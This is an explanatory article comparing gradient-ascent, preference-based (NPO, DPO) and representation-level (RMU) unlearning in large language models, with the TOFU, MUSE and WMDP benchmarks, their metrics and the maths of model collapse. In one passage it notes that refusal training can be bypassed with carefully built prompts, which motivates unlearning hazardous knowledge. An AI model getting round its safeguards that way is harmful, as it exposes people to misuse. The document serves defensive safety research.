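# Gradient-ascent, preference-based and representation-level unlearning in large language models compared

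## What does it mean for a language model to unlearn something?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. For a large language model, the unwanted data might be facts about a private person, the text of a novel, or technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The model's other abilities should stay intact. Most research pursues this through further training, which adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Prompts and filters can also stop a model from discussing a topic, but Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenUnlearning*, which presents a shared software framework for testing unlearning methods, that prompt-based workarounds scale badly as the number of removal requests grows.

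### Why remove knowledge, and why not retrain?

Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, read this and the EU AI Act as implying a need for unlearning. In a typical case, imagined by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) in *TOFU*, a model can answer questions about a private individual who appears in only one Wikipedia article. They doubt that it even makes sense to forget a former president, who appears in countless documents. Copyright is another motive. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles as training data.

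Unlearning hazardous knowledge is meant to prevent misuse rather than protect anyone's rights in a particular text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for it because the usual safeguard, training models to refuse harmful requests, can be bypassed with carefully built prompts. If the knowledge is gone, bypassing the refusal won't reveal it. Much of this knowledge is also useful to defenders, so the paper suggests that companies keep the unmodified model available to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

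Researchers disagree about how thorough the removal has to be. Ren and colleagues think data-protection law may require real removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. Li and colleagues want hazardous knowledge to be irrecoverable even under attack. Li and colleagues' standard seems better for hazardous knowledge, because unlearning was supposed to improve on models that still store the knowledge but don't output it.

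The clean way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and retrain from scratch. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact unlearning and rejects it as requiring too much computation, especially when requests keep arriving. For example, if two people ask for erasure 31 days apart and each request must be met within 30 days, the developer cannot wait and handle both at once. Training corpora run to trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and approximate unlearning processes only a small fraction of that. In the MUSE experiments, the slowest method took about nine seconds per update on eight graphics processors, and each update covered 65,536 tokens. At that rate, ten passes through 0.8 million tokens of unwanted text take less than twenty minutes.

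The *forget set* contains the examples whose content the model should lose. The *retain set* contains examples used to preserve the model's other knowledge during unlearning. In formal definitions it is all the remaining training data, but in practice it is a sample of that data, or even unrelated text. Success is judged against a *retain-only model*, which was never trained on the forget set. Ren and colleagues define the goal as finding the output distribution, among those a method can reach, that is closest to the retain-only model's.

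By that standard, an unlearned model should score about the same as a retain-only model, whose score can be well above zero. Lee and colleagues gave models the openings of passages from the Harry Potter books and compared each continuation with the real one using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that they report from 0 to 100. A model trained on the books scored 99.8. A retain-only model, which had never seen them, still scored 14.3, because any fluent continuation will share some words with the original. On questions about the plot, the trained model scored 59.4 and the retain-only model scored 28.9. An unlearned model that scores zero on either test has over-forgotten, because it does worse than a model that never saw the books.

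Comparing a commercial model with a retrained one is usually impossible. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that full retraining is infeasible at that scale and that outside auditors cannot access the proprietary data. They settle for a looser goal, which is that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should keep everything else.

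### Probability and loss

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. Take a question from TOFU about an invented novelist, Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. After the words "writes in the genre of", a model that has trained on her biography might give the token "Historical" a probability of 0.9. A model that has never met her might give it 0.05 and spread the rest over romance, fantasy, crime and so on. (These two numbers are only for illustration.)

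Cross-entropy loss turns such a probability into a penalty. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and 0.05 costs about 3.0. Certainty costs nothing. As the probability approaches zero the loss grows without limit. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the loss is the average over the tokens:

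$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss $\ell$. The geometric mean probability per token is $e^{-\ell}$, which makes long and short answers comparable. Several measures below use this probability.

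### One objective and three retain losses

Almost every method that works by further training minimizes a sum of two terms, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta; D_r)$$

$D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model loses the unwanted content, and the retain loss $L_r$ rises when the model drifts on everything else. The weight $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much $L_r$ counts relative to $L_f$. At zero, nothing protects the rest of the model, and at a very high value the model hardly changes. The sign of $L_f$ can differ between papers. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) puts a minus in front of $L_f$ because it defines $L_f$ as the prediction error on the forget set, which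 training should increase.

The families of methods differ mainly in the forget loss. There are three usual choices for the retain loss, and many methods can use more than one of them.

The simplest retain loss is cross-entropy on the retain set, which is ordinary training on text the model should not forget. It rewards the model for predicting that text well, whether or not the original model did.

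Another option is to hold the model to its own earlier predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. At each position in the retain text, with $v$ running over the vocabulary, it is

$$\sum_v p_{\text{orig}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. It uses the original model's full probability distribution as the reference, including the probabilities of tokens that did not come next. This takes extra computation because a frozen copy of the original model has to process the same text. Lee and colleagues report that an update took 4.1 seconds with plain gradient ascent, 6.1 seconds with a cross-entropy retain loss, and 7.6 seconds with a KL retain loss.

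The remaining choice works inside the network. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for each token, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Activation matching penalizes the squared distance between the new model's activations and the original's on retain text:

$$\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert_2^2$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation vector for token $t$ at a chosen layer. Li and colleagues use this loss because their forget loss also acts on activations.

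All three protect only what the retain set represents, and researchers disagree about what to put in it. Maini and colleagues expect text close in meaning to the forget set to work best, because unlearning is most likely to damage neighbouring knowledge. Li and colleagues collected such texts on biology and computing, but found that the model relearned some of what it had just lost from them. Their method did better with unrelated text, so they switched to Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

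### TOFU and its measures

Dorna and colleagues name TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used benchmarks for language-model unlearning. They set quite different tasks.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests unlearning on invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 authors, 4,000 pairs in all. They fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, because a looser prompt had produced authors mostly born in the 1970s whose book titles contained "echoes" and "whispers". They then train a base model on all the pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10% of the data), and the model should lose everything about them while keeping what it learned about the others. Because no earlier training data mention these people, the experimenters know exactly where the model's knowledge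 of them came from. A retain-only model also takes little compute to train, since it is the same base model trained only on the remaining authors.

To find out whether a model still has a fact, TOFU compares true and false answers. GPT-4 rewrote each correct answer in other words, since the exact wording used in training might be likely for its phrasing alone, and also produced five false versions with the same structure ("Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction"). The *truth ratio* is the average probability of the false answers divided by the probability of the true paraphrase:

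$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is the paraphrase, $\hat a_i$ are the false answers, and the exponents correct for length. $R$ is small when the model has learned the fact, because it assigns the paraphrase a higher probability than the false answers. If it hasn't learned the fact, it should assign them similar probabilities, so $R$ should be closer to one.

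*Forget quality* compares these ratios with those of the retain-only model. Each model yields one ratio per question in the forget set. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high p-value is good because it means the test does not distinguish the unlearned model from one never trained on the forget-set authors. Values below the customary 0.05 count as failure. A Llama-2-7B model trained on all 200 authors, with no unlearning, scored about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ on the 10% forget set. Unlearning too much also lowers the p-value, because the test detects differences from the retain-only model in either direction.

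TOFU's other measure, *model utility*, summarizes what the model retains after unlearning. It uses three question sets, each less closely related to the forget set than the last: the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. For each set, it records the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's own answer and the correct one, and a version of the truth ratio rescaled so that higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single low value reduces it much more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, if eight of the numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31.

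### MUSE and WMDP

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text of the kind that draws legal complaints. One half uses BBC news articles from after August 2023, with a forget set of 0.8 million tokens and other BBC articles as the retain set. The other half uses the Harry Potter series, 1.1 million tokens, as the forget set and a fan-written encyclopedia about the books as the retain set. This second task is deliberately awkward because the model should lose the novels but keep general knowledge of their world. As in TOFU, the experimenters train the material into a model that lacked it, so a model trained without the forget set is available for comparison.

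Three of the six criteria reflect what an author or publisher would want. The model should not reproduce the text, answer questions that depend on it, or reveal that it was ever in the training data. Lee and colleagues test the third criterion with an attack that tries to tell forget-set articles from unseen ones by how well the model predicts them. Both unusually low and unusually high loss mark an article as part of the forget set, so over-forgetting can cause a model to fail this test too. The other three criteria concern the company running the model. They measure whether the model stays useful, and whether it still does as the forget set grows and as removal requests accumulate.

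The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark targets a field of knowledge, using 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are meant to cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them would not itself help an attacker. None of them appear in the forget set, which consists of biology papers for biosecurity and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity, so the unlearning has to generalize from those documents to the questions. Li and colleagues use the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they were less sure that removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to the model.

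*WMDP accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model scores the correct letter highest of the four. Guessing yields 25%, so unlearning aims to lower accuracy to about that level. Before unlearning, the open model Zephyr-7B got roughly 65% of the biosecurity questions right and 43% of the cybersecurity ones. *MMLU accuracy* is the same kind of score on a broad exam in academic subjects, and unlearning should not lower it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures results with these two accuracies, using WMDP's documents as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set.

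WMDP starts from an off-the-shelf model, which is closer to real use, but nobody has a retain-only version of that model, so accuracy near 25% has to stand in for one. TOFU and MUSE do provide a retain-only model for comparison, but they require preparatory training. Fan and colleagues tested models on an instruction-following benchmark before and after that training and found substantial drops before any unlearning had begun. An apparent loss of general ability at the end of a TOFU run may therefore have come from the preparatory training.

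### Three families, and the dispute over NPO

Gradient-ascent methods raise the prediction loss on the forget set. Preference-based methods adapt the training that developers use to fit chatbots to human preferences, treating the answer to be forgotten as a dispreferred one. Representation-level methods disrupt the model's activations on the forget set. The best known of these, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes these activations towards a random vector.

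These categories overlap, mostly because of negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO is derived from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. When DPO is used for unlearning, the better answer is a refusal such as "I don't know" and the worse one is the fact to be forgotten. NPO drops the refusal and keeps only the worse answer. It is a preference method by origin, but with no preferred answer to move towards, it only pushes the model away from its original predictions, as gradient ascent does.

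Different authors settle this differently:

| Source | Gradient ascent | NPO | Training towards refusals | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | divergence-driven | divergence-driven | rejection-based (includes DPO) | representation misalignment |
| Ren and colleagues | meant to remove | meant to remove | meant to suppress | meant to suppress |
| Qiu and colleagues | text-based | text-based | text-based | activation-based |
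| Li, Geng and colleagues | gradient ascent | preference optimization | preference optimization (DPO) | localized parameter modification |

Lee and colleagues also list gradient ascent and NPO as separate families, and *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) divides the field into gradient-based and preference-based methods. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) separates preference optimization from representation misdirection, but it describes preference optimization as minimizing the likelihood of forget-set samples, which describes gradient ascent equally well.

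Fan and colleagues group methods by what training does to the output. Gradient ascent and NPO are untargeted, meaning they make one answer less likely without specifying what the model should produce instead. DPO with refusals specifies the replacement. This grouping is sensible because that difference should affect how the models fail. Grouping by origin keeps DPO, NPO and NPO's simplified descendant SimNPO together, and has the advantage of separating NPO from gradient ascent, whose collapse it was designed to prevent.

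Method labels affect how results should be read. Of the five methods that Fan and colleagues call divergence-driven, four are NPO or descendants of it, and only gradient difference (gradient ascent plus a cross-entropy retain loss) belongs to the gradient-ascent family proper. Findings about the group are therefore mostly about NPO. In the TOFU paper, Maini and colleagues report results for a method they call "Preference Optimization", but they had found the DPO objective unstable and used ordinary cross-entropy training on "I don't know" answers, so those results apply to neither DPO nor NPO.

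## How does gradient ascent erase text, and why does it make models collapse?

Gradient ascent (GA) is ordinary training with the sign reversed, so each step raises the prediction loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the usual reasoning in *Negative Preference Optimization*: the model learned the forget set by descending this loss, so climbing back up should roughly undo the learning. The forget loss is therefore the prediction loss $\ell$ with a minus sign, averaged over the forget set:

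$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = -\ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One update with step size $\eta$ is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)$. Plain GA has no retain loss.

### One update step

The last layer of a language model gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$, called its logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If $y$ is the token to forget, then $\log p_y = z_y - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and differentiating gives

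$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

GA moves against this gradient. It lowers the target token's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

In the example of the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro, suppose the model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.9, "Romance" 0.06, "Fantasy" 0.03 and one remaining token 0.01. The push on "Historical" is only 0.1. If a step moves each logit by exactly the size of its push, "Historical" drops to 0.886 and "Romance" rises to 0.069. Later in training, "Historical" might be down to 0.01, with "Romance" at 0.9. The push on "Historical" is then 0.99, and the same kind of step cuts its probability to 0.0016 and raises "Romance" to 0.957.

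The factor $1-p$ also appears in ordinary training, where it makes learning slow down by itself. The correction is large when the model gives the right token a low probability, and it fades as that probability approaches one. With the sign reversed, the push is weakest while the model still gives the text a high probability and strongest once it doesn't. In the earlier illustration, a model that had never encountered Montenegro in training gave "Historical" a probability of 0.05. Unlearning should stop there, but the push at 0.05 is 0.95, so GA keeps lowering the probability. It has no later stopping point either, because $\log p$ has no lower bound.

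These updates change weights that the model also uses for everything else. Zhang and colleagues analyze a linear classifier, whose logits are the weights multiplied by an input $x$. Even after the classifier has forgotten an example, the gradient is approximately $x$ at every step, so the weights keep moving by about the same amount and their distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning. They object mainly to its speed and designed NPO to slow it down.

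They call the result *catastrophic collapse*. On TOFU's 5% forget set, model utility under plain GA soon fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, because over-forgetting also lowers it. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) reports the same sequence on the same forget set with Llama-2-7B, both for plain GA and for GA with a cross-entropy or KL retain loss. Two methods in that comparison don't use ascent, and neither collapsed, though one stayed far from the retain-only model.

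### Early results

The first experiments with GA on language models were fairly encouraging. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried to stop the open GPT-Neo models from reciting 200-token passages of their training data. They counted a passage as forgotten, and stopped, once the model did no better on it than on text it had never seen, according to two measures. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct. Extraction likelihood measures how much of the passage the model reproduces, in runs of ten tokens, when prompted with openings of different lengths. For the largest model, the thresholds were about 34% and 5.5%.

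With 32 passages to forget at once, averaged over five random samples, the results were:

| Model size | Memorization accuracy | Average accuracy, 9 classification tests | Average F1, 4 dialogue tests | Passes through the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

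F1 here measures word overlap with a reference reply. Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models unlearn better, and the largest was almost unharmed. But classification accuracy can miss damage to a model's ability to write. In the middle row, accuracy hardly changed, while the dialogue score, which requires the model to write a reply, fell by a quarter.

The size of the forget set also mattered. Forgetting 128 passages at once substantially damaged models of every size. When Jang and colleagues split the same 128 into four groups of 32 and unlearned each group in turn, average performance barely changed, and the later groups took less training than the first. The damage also depended on the kind of text. After ten passes over eight sequences, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points of average accuracy when the sequences were emails from the Enron archive and 4.5 points when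 they were patent backgrounds. Unlearning highly patterned text generally did less damage than unlearning running prose, though Jang and colleagues didn't find out why.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) targeted harmful answers in general. They trained OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama-2-7B to raise the loss on harmful replies, with a KL retain loss on ordinary factual questions. The share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B fell from 54% to 2%, and on harmful questions outside the forget set it fell from 51.5% to 1%. Most of the new replies across the models were whitespace or nonsense, which is severe over-forgetting by the retain-only standard. Yao and colleagues accept such replies, arguing that a developer who has only bad examples can't teach the model what a good answer looks like, and that nonsense is less harmful than bad advice.

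Their trial runs without a retain loss are more informative about GA itself. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful replies had climbed above 60, but OPT-1.3B was still answering harmful questions harmfully. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. One answer only repeated the word "Answer" and some hash signs. So a high loss on the forget set is poor evidence of forgetting, because it covers only the particular replies in the training data, and the model can still give other harmful replies.

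For the TOFU baselines, Maini and colleagues ran plain GA and its variants for five passes on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. With two authors to forget, utility stayed roughly level, but forget quality on Llama never exceeded 0.01, below the 0.05 needed to pass. With ten or twenty authors, some runs reached high forget quality, but the models became unusable. Gibberish could appear after only two passes, even in runs with a retain loss. One model, asked about an invented author's future plans, began with a plausible phrase about a book series and then repeated the word "running".

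The contrast between small and large forget sets may come partly from the number of updates. Maini and colleagues used batches of 32 question-and-answer pairs. A forget set covering two authors has 40 pairs, so five passes make about six updates, whereas one covering twenty authors has 400 pairs and gets about 63. They also tried ten passes on the smallest set without success, but that is only about a dozen updates.

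### Why a retain loss does not fully protect the model

Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds cross-entropy on the retain set to the GA loss:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = -\ell(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell(\theta; D_r)$$

Maini and colleagues found that methods with a retain loss did better than plain GA. But the first term of the sum can fall forever, while the second can't go below zero. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the forget loss is already 10, which means the model gives the unwanted tokens a typical probability of about 0.00005. An update that raises the forget loss to 20 and the retain loss from 1 to 6 lowers the objective from −9 to −14. This counts as progress, even though the model had already effectively forgotten the forget set and the typical probability of a correct token on the retain set has dropped from 0.37 to 0.002.

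The retain loss also becomes strong only after the forget loss has done damage. Cross-entropy on the retain set has the same $1-p$ factor as before, so a retain token with probability 0.95 gets a push of just 0.05, while one the model has forgotten gets nearly 1. This fits the zigzag path that Maini and colleagues saw with GradDiff, where utility dropped sharply as forget quality improved, then slowly recovered as forget quality decayed. They attributed this to an unstable balance between the two losses.

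A third weakness is that each pass covers only a small part of the retain set. Maini and colleagues drew one retain example for each forget example so that compute would scale with the size of the forget set. When the forget set held ten authors, a pass used 200 of the 3,800 remaining pairs.

There is good evidence that the ascent term causes most of the loss of utility. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that GA and GradDiff quickly lost utility on TOFU's 5% and 10% forget sets. Replacing the GA term in GradDiff with another forget loss largely preserved utility.

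The choice of retain loss also matters. Yao and colleagues found that cross-entropy on ordinary questions did not preserve performance well, and that a KL penalty towards the original model's predictions worked best. They also had to use the same format for the forget and retain sets. If the forget set contains questions and answers and the retain set contains book text, the model can learn to garble its output based on format alone.

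GradDiff can still work well if $\lambda$ is tuned carefully. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, settled on 2 for GradDiff and 10 for the KL version, and found both competitive with newer methods. They call the retain loss indispensable for GA-based methods.

### Weighted gradient ascent

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) track the damage step by step using the G-effect, the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the prediction loss on some set of texts. If the G-effect is negative, the next update will raise the prediction loss on those texts, so a good method should have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a zero or positive one on everything else.

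For plain GA on ten TOFU authors with Llama-2-7B, the G-effect on the forget set fell from near zero to about −350,000. The G-effect on other data followed almost the same curve, so the model was losing both kinds of knowledge together. Most of this happened between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. The layers nearest the input were hit hardest, apart from the input embedding itself, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that GA distorts general knowledge. (That reading depends on the view that early layers hold general knowledge and later ones more specific knowledge.)

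Their explanation starts from the identity

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

They call $1/p$ the inverse confidence. It grows as a token becomes less likely, and around step 30 it exceeded $10^{17}$. That number is somewhat misleading, because the gradient on a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. For the target's logit, $\partial p/\partial z_y = p(1-p)$, so the $1/p$ cancels and leaves $1-p$. The practical problem is that GA gives a token with probability 0.01 about ten times the gradient of a token with probability 0.9, although only the second still needs forgetting.

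*Weighted gradient ascent* (WGA) corrects this by multiplying each token's term by a power of its current probability:

$$L_{\text{WGA}} = \sum_{t} p_t^{\,\alpha}\,\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the token at position $t$. With the weight $p_t^{\,\alpha}$ held fixed while taking the gradient, the push on the logit becomes $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives back GA.

| Token probability | Loss | Push under GA | Push under WGA, α = 1 | Push under WGA, α = 5 |
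|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | practically 0 |

Under WGA, a token largely drops out of training once the model has stopped predicting it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe this as a form of early stopping. It applies to each token separately, so training continues to suppress names and dates that the model still recalls after the rest of the sentence has largely dropped out.

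In their TOFU tests with ten authors to forget, Llama-2-7B and a KL retain loss, unweighted GA reduced model utility from 0.63 to zero, while WGA with $\alpha = 5$ left it at 0.64. They also report extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only a short opening to complete an answer word for word. WGA cut extraction strength from 0.77 to 0.005 on the forget set, but also from 0.83 to 0.47 on data the model should have kept, a loss that did not show up in the utility score. The model also failed TOFU's forget-quality test, with a p-value of about $10^{-7}$, although Phi-1.5 passed at 0.27. Wang, Zhou and colleagues aimed to remove as much as possible rather than to match a retain-only model. WGA clearly prevents the collapse, but it is much less certain that it leaves the model as it should be after unlearning.

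### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities have to add up to one, so other tokens gain whatever probability the target loses. As the derivation above shows, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already had. In the Montenegro example, "Romance" gained most because it was already the runner-up. "Romance" is a wrong answer, but the runner-up to a correct answer is often the same answer in other words.

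Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. Before unlearning, they sampled many answers to TOFU questions from a model and sorted them into high, middle and low bands by the probability the model gave them. A second language model rated how close each answer was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. The most likely answers were also the closest in meaning. The researchers then tracked the probability of each band during unlearning with a 10% forget set.

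Under GA, the high band rose at first because the model became more likely to produce similar wordings as it lost the exact one, which Li, Wang and colleagues call the *squeezing effect*. Further training then destroyed these answers along with everything else. When asked about the parents of an invented author, the final model, a Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, repeated "always" until it reached the length limit. That answer scored 0.00, a perfect result for forgetting, on all three of the study's automatic metrics.

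This probably also explains why Yao and colleagues' model still gave harmful advice at 200 batches, even though its loss on the listed harmful replies was enormous. GA had suppressed particular sentences, and their probability had moved to similar ones.

The proposed remedy also pushes down the likely alternatives. In the token-level version, Li, Wang and colleagues replace the target token with a mixture of that token and the model's top few predictions. If $q_v$ is the share of an alternative $v$ among those predictions and $\lambda$ is the weight of the mixture, the upward push on $v$ changes from $p_v$ to $p_v - \lambda q_v$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is large enough. In their experiments, the probabilities of the target and closely related alternatives fell together.

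### When stopping early is enough

Plain GA does most of its damage late, so an obvious fix is to stop in time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that before about step 20 of their run, the effect on the forget set could exceed the harm to other data. Jang and colleagues stopped at their threshold and did little damage to a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Their conditions were favourable. They unlearned only a few dozen passages at a time, their model wasn't tiny, and success was easy to test because they aimed only to stop the model reciting exact text.

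Larger forget sets are harder to unlearn without damaging the rest of the model. After unlearning, Wang, Han and colleagues averaged the weights of the original and unlearned models, choosing the mixture so that performance on other data stayed near its original level. This undoes part of the unlearning, much as stopping earlier would. After this averaging, plain GA on Llama-2-7B still worked well with two TOFU authors to forget, and extraction strength on the forget set fell from 0.80 to 0.13. With ten authors it fell only from 0.77 to 0.70, because almost all the forgetting in that run had depended on damage to the rest of the model.

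Stopping early has a further drawback when the goal is to erase facts rather than exact passages, because related answers gain probability in the early phase of GA. The ten-author results for Phi-1.5 seem to show this. After the same averaging, extraction strength fell from 0.56 to 0.30 on the original answers but stayed at about 0.24 on paraphrases of them.

Early stopping works better when GA is combined with a retain loss. In the KL version of GA on Llama-2-7B, again with ten authors and the same averaging, Wang, Han and colleagues found that tuning the stopping point lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.095 to 0.023 and raised it on the other data from 0.72 to 0.79. With twenty authors, extraction strength on the forget set fell less, from 0.28 to 0.22.

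## How do preference-based methods limit the collapse?

Gradient ascent (GA) makes its largest updates on answers the model is already unlikely to give. Preference-based methods, which build on direct preference optimization (DPO), shrink these updates as an answer becomes less likely, and some also train the model on what to write instead.

### From DPO to NPO

For a question $x$, let $y_w$ be the preferred answer and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model, and minimizes

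$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the reference model or the dispreferred answer loses it. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets how soon the loss levels off once the two answers are far apart.

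A forget set contains only dispreferred answers, so Zhang and colleagues delete the $y_w$ term. Writing $r = p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio that remains, they get the loss for negative preference optimization (NPO):

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

The reference model never changes, so $\nabla\log r$ equals $\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the chain rule gives

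$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta\log r = W\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

The factor after $W$ is the gradient of GA, so each answer gets the GA update multiplied by its own weight. That weight depends on how far the answer has fallen since training began:

| $\log r$ | $W$, β = 0.01 | $W$, β = 0.1 | $W$, β = 1 | NPO loss, β = 0.1 |
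|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| −10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 | 6.3 |
| −50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | practically 0 | 0.13 |

Under GA, the weight would be 1 in every row. The log-ratio $\log r$ is summed over all the tokens in the answer. For a 30-token answer, $\log r = -10$ means that a typical token has kept 72% of its original probability, and $-50$ means it has kept 19%. At $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's weight is therefore close to zero by the time a typical token has fallen to about a fifth of its original probability.

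As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any $r$, and so does $W$, which turns NPO into GA. For small $\beta$, $\log(1+r^\beta)$ is approximately $\log 2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\log r$, so the NPO loss is approximately $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log r$. The first term is constant during training, and the second is the GA loss for the whole answer plus another constant.

NPO's loss also cannot fall below zero. With gradient difference, an update that raises the retain loss by 5 still lowers the total loss if it lowers the forget term by 10. With NPO, at $\log r = -50$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the forget term can fall by only another 0.13, so further forgetting can no longer offset such a large rise in the retain loss.

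### How slowly does NPO diverge?

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about the speed of divergence for logistic regression, a model with two possible labels and a single layer of weights. It concerns $n$ forget examples, with no more examples than weights. The examples must be linearly independent and nearly orthogonal to each other, with inner products no larger than a constant divided by $n$. Their lengths must lie between fixed bounds, the starting weights cannot be too large, and for NPO the step size $\eta$ is at most 1. After $t$ steps, the distance from the starting model is, up to constants,

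$$\text{GA: } \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{C\eta t}{n}\right)$$

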